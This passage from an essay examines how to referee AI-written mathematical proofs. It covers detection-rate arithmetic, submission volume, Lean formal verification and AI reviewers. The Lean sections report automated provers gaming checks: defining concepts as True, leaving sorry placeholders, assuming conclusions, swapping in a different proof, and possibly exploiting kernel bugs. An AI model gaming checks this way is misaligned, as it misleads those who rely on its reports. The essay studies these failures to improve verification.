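Sometimes the reply is a repaired proof. Suppose the referee points out that no single function with finite area lies above all the functions n²xⁿ(1 − x), and the model replies, "We split the interval at 0.9. To the left of 0.9, all the functions stay below 5, so the standard theorem applies and the area there shrinks to 0. We can make the remaining piece as short as we like by moving the split closer to 1, so its contribution is negligible."

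The reply is correct about the left-hand piece, but the error is now in calling the right-hand piece "negligible". For n = 100, the total area is close to 1, and all but about 0.0003 of it lies to the right of 0.9. For any split point below 1, nearly all the area lies to the right once n is large enough. A referee who had asked for a bound would now have one, but the more detailed proof would still reach the same false conclusion.

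There seems to be no controlled experiment on how often models do this in prose proofs, but there are a few examples of failed repair in formal proofs. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) describes a model that was given its own failed proof, told that it had failed, and returned exactly the same text. In another case, Lean's error message showed that it did not recognise the name of a lemma, and the model used that name again in its next attempt. Lean rejects such an attempt immediately, but in a prose proof somebody has to notice the error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted research manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro repaired a major error and a checking system then found another that broke the proof.

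A reply can also prove slightly less than the paper needs. This is easy to miss even in formal work. For example, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the theorem first offered to them was a bit too weak for the announced claim (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Before reading the new proof, a referee should therefore compare the statement in the reply with the sentence that raised the question.

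### When any correct argument will do

One might object that none of this matters. The referee wants to know whether the lemma is true, and a correct proof in the reply shows that it is, whatever the model was doing when it wrote the paper.

When a referee asks about a precise, self-contained step, a new proof is an adequate answer. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) contains seven technical lemmas and propositions proved by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The human authors developed the main ideas themselves, then had the models generate these proofs one at a time and reviewed each carefully before including it. If a referee queried one of the seven and a model supplied a completely different proof that the referee could follow to the end, the paper would lose nothing.

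Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, explain what such a reply leaves open. A reader who wants to know whether a result is true needs a check of the right statement, and one who wants to know whether a particular derivation is right also needs a check that follows that derivation. They would mark a claim that holds by a different argument as "proof-changed", and their procedure forbids an AI to repair the author's argument silently. A journal would want the same, because the printed paper should contain the proof that the referee accepted, and later sections may use something from the original proof.

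The objection also assumes that the referee checks the whole reply. If they only find it plausible, as they do with much of the paper, they have two unchecked arguments for the step.

Referees check proofs selectively, so they also use an author's answers to judge the steps they did not ask about. Suppose a proof leaves out 40 routine steps and the referee asks about five. An author who answers all five from their notes has probably worked out the other 35. But a model can compose five correct arguments on request without having worked out the rest, so its answers establish only those five steps. The referee could treat the five as a random sample, but it would be very small. Even if 45 per cent of all such steps were wrong, five chosen at random would all be right about one time in twenty. The inference from a human author's answers can fail too. Wiles had answered Katz's questions for most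 of the summer before one of them exposed a serious gap in his proof.

### What could replace the author's memory

If the signatory kept the full record of the run, the referee could look up what the model had done at the doubtful step. The record might contain the bound that the paper omits, in which case the gap would be only in the write-up. It might show that the model looked for a bound, failed, and then wrote "standard", and the referee would then know exactly what to question. If the record contains nothing on the step, the referee at least knows that there is no earlier work to report.

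Such records are of limited use to a referee. The attempt on the Riemann hypothesis described at the start ran to about 31 million tokens, and developers often hide part of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also points to evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. OpenAI released a reasoning document with the quantum proof, and Yuen found the document interesting but opaque. It states the problem, jumps to the right construction without the explanation Yuen wanted, and then calculates that the construction works.

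The referee could also question a fresh model that has seen only the paper. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a harness that does something similar. When a critic that has followed the proof through earlier rounds accepts it, the harness calls a new critic that doesn't receive the author model's thinking. If a fresh model can fill the gap and the referee can verify the result, the step is sound, though this doesn't show that anyone had filled the gap before. If the fresh model only approves the step, the referee learns less because, as Idrissi warns, different models' errors are not independent.

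The referee can make approval more informative by changing the problem. *Position* (2026) describes a general way to test an explanation by altering whatever was presented as decisive in it and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Here the referee could replace n with n² and ask a fresh model to justify the convergence step again. If the model justifies the false version as readily as the true one, its justification of the true one provides very little evidence that the step is correct.

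The referee could also examine the signatory orally, while the signatory has no access to a model. Idrissi follows the mathematician Pavel Etingof's advice to young colleagues to use the tools but understand the results and be able to explain them, and an oral examination would test this directly. Because referees are normally anonymous, an editor would probably have to conduct the examination or pass on the referee's questions. The examination would quickly expose a signatory who had only been forwarding messages, and a signatory who did well could answer later questions as an ordinary author does.

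A good explanation would not show that the proof was correct. In the spring of 1993 Wiles presented his argument in a lecture course at Princeton so that Katz could check it. The graduate students soon stopped coming, leaving Katz as the only person in the audience. Both men missed the error that Katz's e-mails exposed that summer.

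## How reliable a favourable report is when submissions multiply

People who use a published theorem rarely see what the referee asked or how the author answered. They know only that a journal accepted the paper, and must judge from that how likely the proof is to be correct. This likelihood depends on how good referees are at finding errors and on how many wrong papers reach them.

### What passing is worth

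Let p be the share of refereed papers that contain a fatal error, and let d, the detection rate, be the share of those errors that refereeing catches. Among N papers, pN are wrong and referees catch pdN of them, so p(1 − d)N wrong papers get through. If referees never reject a correct paper, N − pdN papers pass in all. The share of wrong papers among those that pass is therefore

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

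The table works this out for 1,000 papers, using four pairs of values made up for illustration.

| p | d | Wrong papers | Caught | Wrong papers that pass | All papers that pass | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60% | 60 | 36 | 24 | 964 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 820 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 25% | 300 | 75 | 225 | 925 | 24.3% |
| 2% | 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 995 | 1.5% |

If referees catch 60 per cent of fatal errors, one in 40 of the papers they pass is wrong when 6 per cent of submissions are wrong, and one in seven when 30 per cent are. If they also catch fewer errors at the higher error rate, because the writing no longer contains signs of them, nearly a quarter of the papers they pass are wrong.

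The bottom row shows that if a model's proofs are wrong only 2 per cent of the time, even very weak refereeing could leave a cleaner literature than the human authors in the top row produced with much better referees. So anyone who objects that referees are bad at checking AI-written proofs also needs a reason to think that many of those proofs are wrong.

But the referees contributed very little to that good result. Before refereeing, the odds that a paper is wrong are p to 1 − p, and after a favourable report they are p(1 − d) to 1 − p. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 1 − d, whatever p is. When d is 25 per cent, a favourable report lowers a 2 per cent chance of error to 1.5 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance to 24.3 per cent.

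Neither the referee nor the reader knows p or d. The closest thing to an estimate of d is the editors' guess that about half of referees do a good job. If a good job meant catching every fatal error and a bad job meant catching none, d would be 52 per cent. But those editors were thinking of human authors. For AI-written proofs, p changes from one model to the next. In First Proof's June batch, 22 of 39 solutions failed. With p that high, if referees caught 60 per cent of the errors, about a third of the papers they passed would be wrong.

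A journal can't work out p and d from its own files either, because the files contain only the errors that referees found, and their share of all submissions is p times d. If referees find a fatal error in 3 per cent of papers, p could be 5 per cent and d 60 per cent, in which case about 2 per cent of the papers that pass are wrong. But p could also be 30 per cent and d 10 per cent, in which case about 28 per cent are wrong.

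### Selection and second attempts

The formula leaves out several things that happen at real journals. One is that referees sometimes reject correct papers, for instance because they can't follow the proof. If they rejected a tenth of the correct papers in the table's second row, the share of wrong papers among those that pass would rise from 14.6 to 16 per cent.

Selection for importance could matter more. Experts who give quick opinions assume that the proof is correct, and an incorrect proof can claim a stronger theorem than any correct one could. Suppose they recommend 10 per cent of the correct papers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If 6 per cent of a journal's submissions are wrong, 11 per cent of the papers it sends to technical referees will be wrong.

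Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal. A mathematician who learns that their main theorem is false will normally withdraw it, since the next editor may well ask the same expert. A signatory who can't follow the proof and has other papers in circulation has less to lose by resubmitting it unchanged. If d is 60 per cent and referees are independent, the chance that three journals all catch the error is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so 78 per cent of wrong papers would be accepted by one of them. If 30 per cent of papers start out wrong, about a quarter of those eventually accepted would be wrong. Wrong papers would also take up a disproportionate share of referees' time, because each goes through refereeing about twice on average.

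### How often papers are wrong

The most useful recent evidence on p comes from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, one of the five researchers, summarises their October study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a group blog for mathematicians. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples, cases in which the theorem as stated is false. They then verified each counterexample and graded how much damage it did.

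| Outcome | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The bottom row, which the researchers call major errors, contains 39 papers from the older group and two from the newer one. If the true rate had stayed the same, a sample of 137 would contain two or fewer such papers only about one time in a hundred, so the rate probably did fall. The size of the fall is much less certain, because two papers out of 137 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent.

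Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this before posting a draft. If so, p really has fallen. But he adds that part of the effect may come from partly AI-generated papers, since a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. In that case, the errors could still be there.

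The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that a journal's files can't. The study reports p multiplied by the share of errors that the search finds. Suppose 10 per cent of both the older and the newer papers were wrong, and the search found 60 per cent of the errors in the older papers but only 15 per cent in the newer ones. The study would then report 6 per cent for the older papers and 1.5 per cent for the newer ones.

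However, hidden AI errors probably can't account for the whole fall. Gehrunger says that over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in those two months. Even if the search had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers, the reported rate would have dropped only from about 6 per cent to 4.5 per cent. For it to drop to 1.5 per cent this way, far more authors would have to be using AI without saying so. Luck could explain some of the fall, but the authors' own checks seem likely to explain much of it. The researchers could test this by planting known errors in human and AI-written papers and counting how many the model finds in each.

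The 6 per cent is also only a rough estimate of p. A search for counterexamples can't find a bad proof of a true theorem, and for many theorems a counterexample would be very hard to construct even if one existed. Both limitations make the true figure higher. On the other hand, these papers may not have been refereed, and their authors may correct some of the errors before submission.

When authors use a model to remove every error it can find, p in the formula falls, but so does d, because the errors left for the referee are more difficult. If 1.5 per cent of papers are wrong and referees still catch 60 per cent of the errors, 0.6 per cent of the papers that pass are wrong. If they catch only 25 per cent, the share is 1.1 per cent. That is still very good, and it's a good reason for authors to run these checks.

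### What reached one conference

Authors who check their drafts with AI lower p, but other people use the same tools to submit papers that nobody has checked. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their work at such conferences, and their papers consist largely of proofs, so the committees face many of the same problems as mathematics journals.

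The conference received about 50 per cent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Six of those were so obviously bad that he didn't need to send them to outside experts. The other six were harder to recognise, and one got positive scores from experts who had read only the polished first few pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance.

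The experts had not broken any rule. At SODA and similar conferences, the committee promises to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, and reads the rest at its discretion. This made sense when someone who wrote ten good pages had usually done the work behind them, but now a careless submitter can learn from the rule which pages have to be good.

Twelve papers out of 42 is 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the table above. But a low-quality paper need not contain a fatal error, and these 42 were one committee member's share of the submissions. SODA had removed authors' names, so Kretschmer could only guess who was responsible. He suspects a mixture of cranks, irresponsible researchers and AI companies that want to show their models outperforming people.

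One group of authors confirmed in their reply to the reviews that a language model had written their entire paper and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model further.

This turns the referee into an unpaid grader. The developers learn from each report which errors a specialist noticed. A model trained on enough reports should make fewer of those errors, which lowers p, but it would not learn from them to avoid the errors that specialists miss, so d for its next papers would fall as well. Whether readers end up better off depends on whether p or d falls faster, and the referees would have no way to tell which does.

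### Reading 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives an idea of how much checking one company can create. It contained 722 manuscripts, which the company grouped into 372 families of related results. A family can include several proofs or consequences of the same theorem, so there were far fewer solved problems than papers. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an internal model that the company began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September.

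Referees spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, so reading all 722 once would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or between three and four years of full-time work for one person. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said that 300 main results had been put into Lean, out of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. Reading only the other 419 would still take about 3,400 to 4,200 hours.

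OpenAI selected its release from about 4,000 problems. Even for a company with such a strong model, it is difficult to pick out the correct proofs from a large number of failures. Suppose the model had produced a candidate proof for every problem and OpenAI's internal checks had caught 99 per cent of the wrong ones. About 37 of the 372 published families, or one in ten, would still be wrong, because there were so many wrong proofs to begin with. The real share is probably lower, since Lean covers many of the results and a model can return no proof when it fails. OpenAI warns in its repository that results without a Lean version may still contain errors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

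A single wrong sign led to the three withdrawals. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), the conventions in one paper required a −1 where the proof had used +1. With the right sign, a count that should have been zero was nonzero, and a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. A referee looking for the difficult ideas could easily have accepted that line as routine. Two more manuscripts used the same construction, so OpenAI had to withdraw them too.

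Errors can spread in the same way through papers that nobody has withdrawn. One of the most important results in the release is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof takes 62 pages and, as Leech and colleagues point out, depends on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 3 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, the chance of at least one in the whole argument would be nearly 9 per cent. A referee who checked only the 62 pages, even perfectly, could miss a fatal error in one of the other two papers and approve a theorem that hasn't been proved.

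### The $5 million

Nine days after the release, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million of this. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) put it at about $7,000 a paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert's time at consultants' rates. That would be several times as long as a referee normally spends.

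The foundation will award the money through proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities that help researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them, not as a fee for reading papers. Some of the $15 million isn't cash. Anthropic's contribution, for example, includes computing power and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网.

Even a generous fee would not create more experts, and the few who can follow a paper would have to give up something else to read it. Some mathematicians also resent having to find the time. The Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (quoted in Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026).

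OpenAI does not have to send its papers to journals. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) observes that a company gains more from a press release than from a journal publication, and asks why it should submit its models' output to a journal. Individual mathematicians must still submit to journals because they need publications to get jobs and grants.

Their papers are already the larger burden. Craven reports that arXiv's mathematics section received 4,040 papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, an increase of 56 per cent. Comparing two single months is crude, but Harlev finds that monthly postings have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics, and that even algebraic geometry has changed significantly. The increase from January to August is 2,267 papers a month, about three times OpenAI's entire release. If authors submitted all of these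 extra papers to journals, reading each one once would take an extra 18,000 to 23,000 hours every month.

Harlev uses arXiv as an imperfect proxy for journal submissions, because authors never submit some of their drafts and wait before submitting others. Craven expects the extra papers to reach journals a few weeks after they appear on arXiv. He doesn't think the journals can absorb 50 per cent more submissions, and considers it reasonable to expect more than twice as many in January 2027 as a year earlier.

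### When writing was the slow part

Until recently, as Craven puts it, the speed of thought and typing still limited how much mathematics people could produce. This limit unintentionally protected referees. An author who needs six months to write a paper can't submit one every week, and has good reason to look for a fatal error early. Authors and referees were also largely the same people. Someone who published two papers a year, each with one technical referee, could do an equal share of refereeing by writing two reports, which took 16 to 20 hours in total.

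Craven says he can now press a button and get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem in his area. He thinks he could probably produce two a day and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be quite subtle. That would make him an unusually conscientious user of AI, but he would still spend only about half a day on each paper, while a referee would need a full day or more to check it. He would have to referee for at least two days to repay the time spent checking one day's papers.

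Computing costs are harder to compare because companies report them differently. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems in August at roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices it charges customers. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. For the October papers, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. At about $1,000 a day, the rate theHigherGeometer had in mind, refereeing one paper would cost a little over $1,000. If OpenAI spent as much on each failed problem as on each solved one, each success cost it about ten times the estimate, which would be more than the refereeing, though OpenAI chose to spend that money and referees are unpaid.

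When a paper takes little time to write, it can be worth submitting even if it will probably be rejected. Few people would spend six months on a proof that had a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, but many would spend an afternoon. The author can then rely on the journal's referees to find out whether the proof is right.

Careful authors are also under pressure to publish quickly. Mathematicians reward whoever solves a problem first, so Harlev argues that anyone who wants to succeed by this measure should use AI to solve as many problems as possible and spend no more time than necessary on the writing. If some people do this, others have to follow or risk losing their results to them. Harlev himself became anxious that someone else would publish first while he was reworking a proof he had already verified. An author who spends weeks understanding a proof makes the referee's job easier, but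 a competitor may finish in that time.

Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, cites an estimate that at least 2 per cent of submissions across the sciences come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research to people who need publications. He worries that a future mill could sell correct mathematics instead, using AI to choose problems, solve a small percentage of them and formalise the proofs to catch mistakes. Journals don't test whether submitters know what is in their papers, and a buyer could rewrite the text to defeat any AI detector. Such a mill might have a very low p, but it would still take up referees' time and give its customers credit for work they hadn't done.

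The number of referees doesn't grow with the number of papers, and Craven expects it to fall. Editors look for referees among people they know or who have published in the area. If they avoid those who mostly publish AI-generated work, the remaining experts get even more requests. If they don't realise that someone's papers were AI-generated, they may ask a person who isn't an expert. Craven also doubts that mathematicians will keep refereeing out of fairness when much of what they receive comes from models that never referee in return.

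A rough calculation shows how these effects combine. In the table's first row, 60 of 1,000 papers are wrong, referees catch 36 of those, and 2.5 per cent of the papers that pass are wrong. If journals also receive 500 AI-written papers, 30 per cent of them wrong, and total refereeing hours stay the same, each paper gets two-thirds of the time it used to get. If the detection rate falls in proportion, from 60 to 40 per cent, then 126 of the 210 wrong papers pass, and they make up 8.9 per cent of accepted papers. The number of wrong papers accepted rises more than fivefold, from 24 to 126, although submissions rise by only half.

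Some of those 126 come from the original authors, who are as careful as before. Referees now miss 36 of these authors' 60 wrong papers, up from 24, because they have less time to read each paper.

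## Checking by machine: formal proofs and AI reviewers

In 1998, long before language models wrote proofs, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined a few hundred pages of mathematics with a huge amount of computer calculation. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it about a dozen referees. After several years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify it completely, and the journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write out the whole argument as a formal proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that this took more than a decade and ended in 2014. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists the proofs of the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem among those too complex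 for any person to verify alone.

AI has since made formalisation much faster. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom announced a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents directed by mathematicians and engineers built on earlier formalisations and wrote the 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The company reported that the work exposed errors in the published human arguments, most of them minor. Referees and later readers had missed them for decades.

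### What goes into a Lean check and what comes out

The earlier step "by standard convergence" was right for the functions nxⁿ(1 − x) and wrong for n²xⁿ(1 − x). Lean's library contains the dominated convergence theorem, but anyone using it has to supply a bounding function and prove that it meets the theorem's conditions. The author can do this for nxⁿ(1 − x) with the constant 1 and a short proof, but no such function exists for n²xⁿ(1 − x), so the author can't complete the proof.

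A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof, and it usually imports a particular version of the Mathlib library. The proof may be a list of high-level commands, some of which search for an argument automatically. Lean expands these into one long expression that spells out every inference, and the kernel then checks that this expression proves the statement. The kernel rejects a bad expression whether a person, a search program or a language model came up with the commands. This is why Gusev and Bernal Neira say that people need to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning.

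Lean prints an error if the check fails. If the check succeeds, the statement follows from Lean's rules and the axioms (statements accepted without proof) used in the proof, which Lean can list on request. *ProofEvolve* (2026) accepts a proof only if it has no unfinished parts, the kernel accepts it for the stated theorem, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also rejects proofs that use the command `native_decide`, because that command relies on an additional axiom outside the standard kernel.

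### Files that compile but prove too little

Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that makes it accept an unproved claim as proved. People use it as a placeholder while they work on the rest of a proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one model on one benchmark because they relied on this placeholder. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) reports a similar problem with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose success rate on one set of 500 problems fell from 15.1 to 7.3 per cent once proofs with a remaining `sorry` no longer counted.

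This is easy to catch because the placeholder appears in the list of axioms, but a trick inside a definition does not appear there. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes how such shortcuts kept turning up during the development of one automatic system. At first an empty file compiled. After the developers required at least one substantive declaration, the system defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as `True`. When they told it not to trivialise definitions, it produced a correct definition but left out the theorem. Later a `sorry` turned up inside an auxiliary definition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) adds that a file can assume its own conclusion as a hypothesis.

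A theorem can also be empty without any trick. Lean accepts this one:

`theorem odd_fact (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)`

In Lean, the theorem that every natural number below zero equals itself plus one is true, because Lean's natural numbers start at zero and there are none below it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report a similar problem in a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of gases as collections of particles. One statement was about all functions in a certain "test class", but the only function in that class was the zero function. Lean had accepted the statement, and a human reviewer noticed the problem.

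Default values also cause surprises, because Lean's library gives every expression a value, even expressions that mathematicians would call undefined. Eigner and colleagues mention that the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers is 0 in Lean. The library also assigns 0 to an integral that doesn't exist, so one can prove in Lean that the area under 1/(1 − x) between 0 and 1 is 0, although it is infinite. Experienced users know these conventions and guard against them, but a referee who has never used Lean may take such a theorem at face value.

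If a mistranslation makes the theorem false, nobody can complete the formal proof unless the checker has a bug. The mistranslations that survive therefore leave a true statement, which may be weaker than the paper's, vacuous, or about something else. Anyone comparing the formal statement with the paper's should look especially for extra hypotheses, a class of objects that is too small, and a weaker conclusion.

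### Comparing the two statements

Lean often accepts mistranslated statements. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2025 benchmark for which models translated problems into Lean. An automatic filter for meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then removed more. A 2026 audit found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including conditions that nothing can satisfy. In an example from Eigner and colleagues, a translation changed "odd" to "prime" and still compiled. They also mention a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and had other AI systems do most of the checking for meaning, but many of its statements were wrong.

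Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is still far less work than refereeing the proof, because the reader only has to check the statement and its definitions, which are usually a small part of the file. The size of that part depends on the subject. Volunteers certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, because it uses concepts that Mathlib's users know well. A theorem in a new area may need fifty new definitions, each built on others, and if a model wrote them, someone has to read them all.

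Several groups have turned this comparison into a procedure. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a reviewing agent compares the original statement, its typeset version and the Lean version before anyone works on the proof, and it may not edit any of them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds numerical tests and a check for empty statements. An agent may fix easy mistakes such as a wrong sign, but sends other failures to a person. Eigner and colleagues propose changing one hypothesis or constant at a time and rerunning the check. If the proof still works without a hypothesis that ought to matter, the statement probably doesn't mean what its author thinks it means.

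Anyone who knows exactly what the theorem is supposed to say can make this comparison, even if they couldn't have found the proof and don't understand it. In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) looked closely at AI agents' claimed proof of a famous conjecture in number theory and found that the agents had proved a weaker statement. That proof was in ordinary prose, but a Lean proof of the weaker statement would have compiled.

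### A correct Lean proof of a wrong paper

Suppose the Lean statement matches the paper's. The theorem is then true, but the proof in the paper can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The theorem says that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. A user presented the argument to GPT-6 Astra as their own and asked for it in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean file compiled would have thought the original argument was fine.

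This isn't surprising if a system counts as successful whenever its Lean code compiles. Eigner and colleagues point out that the model keeps revising until Lean accepts the result, and that replacing the author's argument achieves this as well as translating it.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both arguments sum infinitely many terms arranged on a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the distance from the centre in the paper, and like the inverse fourth power in Lean. The sum is finite for any power above the second, so the paper's version looks right, but the Lean proof doesn't establish it. Elsewhere, the Lean bound contains a quantity missing from the paper's,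 and the two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't say it is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. So no translator can be faithful on every possible text. But mathematicians can often see that a particular translation is right, just as programmers can often see that a particular program stops.

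A Lean proof that differs from the paper's proof still settles the main theorem, but anyone who wants to cite a lemma from the paper can't rely on it, because Lean may have checked a weaker lemma or none. One way to avoid this problem is to rely on the formal version directly. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on a theorem from an OpenAI manuscript, but its author relied on a formal proof instead of the manuscript's text. Without having to trust OpenAI or its model, the author reused parts of OpenAI's Lean code unchanged, fixed which axioms the proof could use, checked it with a second, independent kernel, and compared the final list with other people's published data.

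### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a formal check could not do what a proof does. They were criticising program verification, which tries to prove formally that software does what it should. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem after other people have read the proof, criticised it, simplified it, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not because a chain of symbols obeys the rules. On this view a proof is a message between people, and refereeing is an early stage of a much longer process, which a formal verification never enters if nobody reads it.

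In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". Their three objections to machine-checked proofs concern definitions, software and usefulness.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the trouble with definitions using Euler's formula, which says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. Euler assumed that the solid was convex and in one piece. A picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4, and mathematicians needed about a century to settle which solids the formula covers. They are right that no proof checker can decide which solids it should cover. But if Euler had written a definition that included the picture frame, no proof would have compiled in Lean, because the theorem would have been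 false. If his definition had been too narrow, the proof would have compiled, and anyone could have read the restriction that his prose left unstated.

The objection about software is more worrying. To trust a Lean proof, you have to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton recall Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that reading a program's source code can't show that it is safe, because the tools that process it may be corrupt. They also describe a recent series of bugs, which the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". By their account, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you eventually reach 1.) An independent checker called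 Nanoda also accepted the false proof, because it had the same flaw.

A human mathematician would rarely find such a bug by accident while trying to prove something. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work is more likely to find one, since exploiting the bug may be easier than proving the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton add that a single contradiction in a shared library would let anyone prove anything. A kernel bug or a false axiom can have this effect, though a badly chosen definition doesn't. Still, a bug in a checker is much easier to deal with than an unreliable referee, because nobody can make a referee reliable and then have them reread every paper they passed. Once someone reports a bug, the developers can fix the checker and recheck all the old proofs, which takes computing time but no specialist's time.

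Their last objection is that, even if everything else works, an unreadable proof shows only that the theorem is verified and offers no technique that a student could use on another problem. This is a real loss for mathematics. But readers mainly hope to learn from a referee's approval whether the theorem is true, and the Lean check is far better evidence of that. The check is enough for someone who only needs the theorem as a step in another proof.

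The best reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that the social process was partly a way of coping with proofs that nobody could check completely. A referee has to trust the author because the referee reads only part of the proof, but a proof assistant's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author of a checked theorem. People still have to agree on definitions and decide which theorems are interesting, and for that the 1979 account seems as good as ever. DeMillo and Lipton don't want to outlaw Lean proofs. They would like an AI company to pick one theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society who can explain it and answer questions. That would show whether anybody understands the proof, but the audience would be unlikely to catch a small error such as a wrong sign.

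### How an AI reviewer searches for errors

Even if journals adopt Riehl's proposal to require formal proofs, they will receive papers without them for some time, and the prose around a formal proof needs checking too. Many authors and some journals now use AI reviewers for this.

The simplest method is to give a model the paper and ask whether the proof is correct. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) split this task between two models in a system called OSVerify. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, with the full text available throughout. The validator receives one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms any serious error.

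This works because models judge a specific suspected error more accurately than a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on solutions to the First Proof problems. When it judged whole solutions, it rated a randomly chosen wrong one more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 68 per cent of the time. When it judged individual suspected errors, it ranked a serious one above a harmless one 90 per cent of the time.

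An AI reviewer also has the advantage over a human referee of not getting bored, so OSVerify can examine the routine steps that a referee would take on trust.

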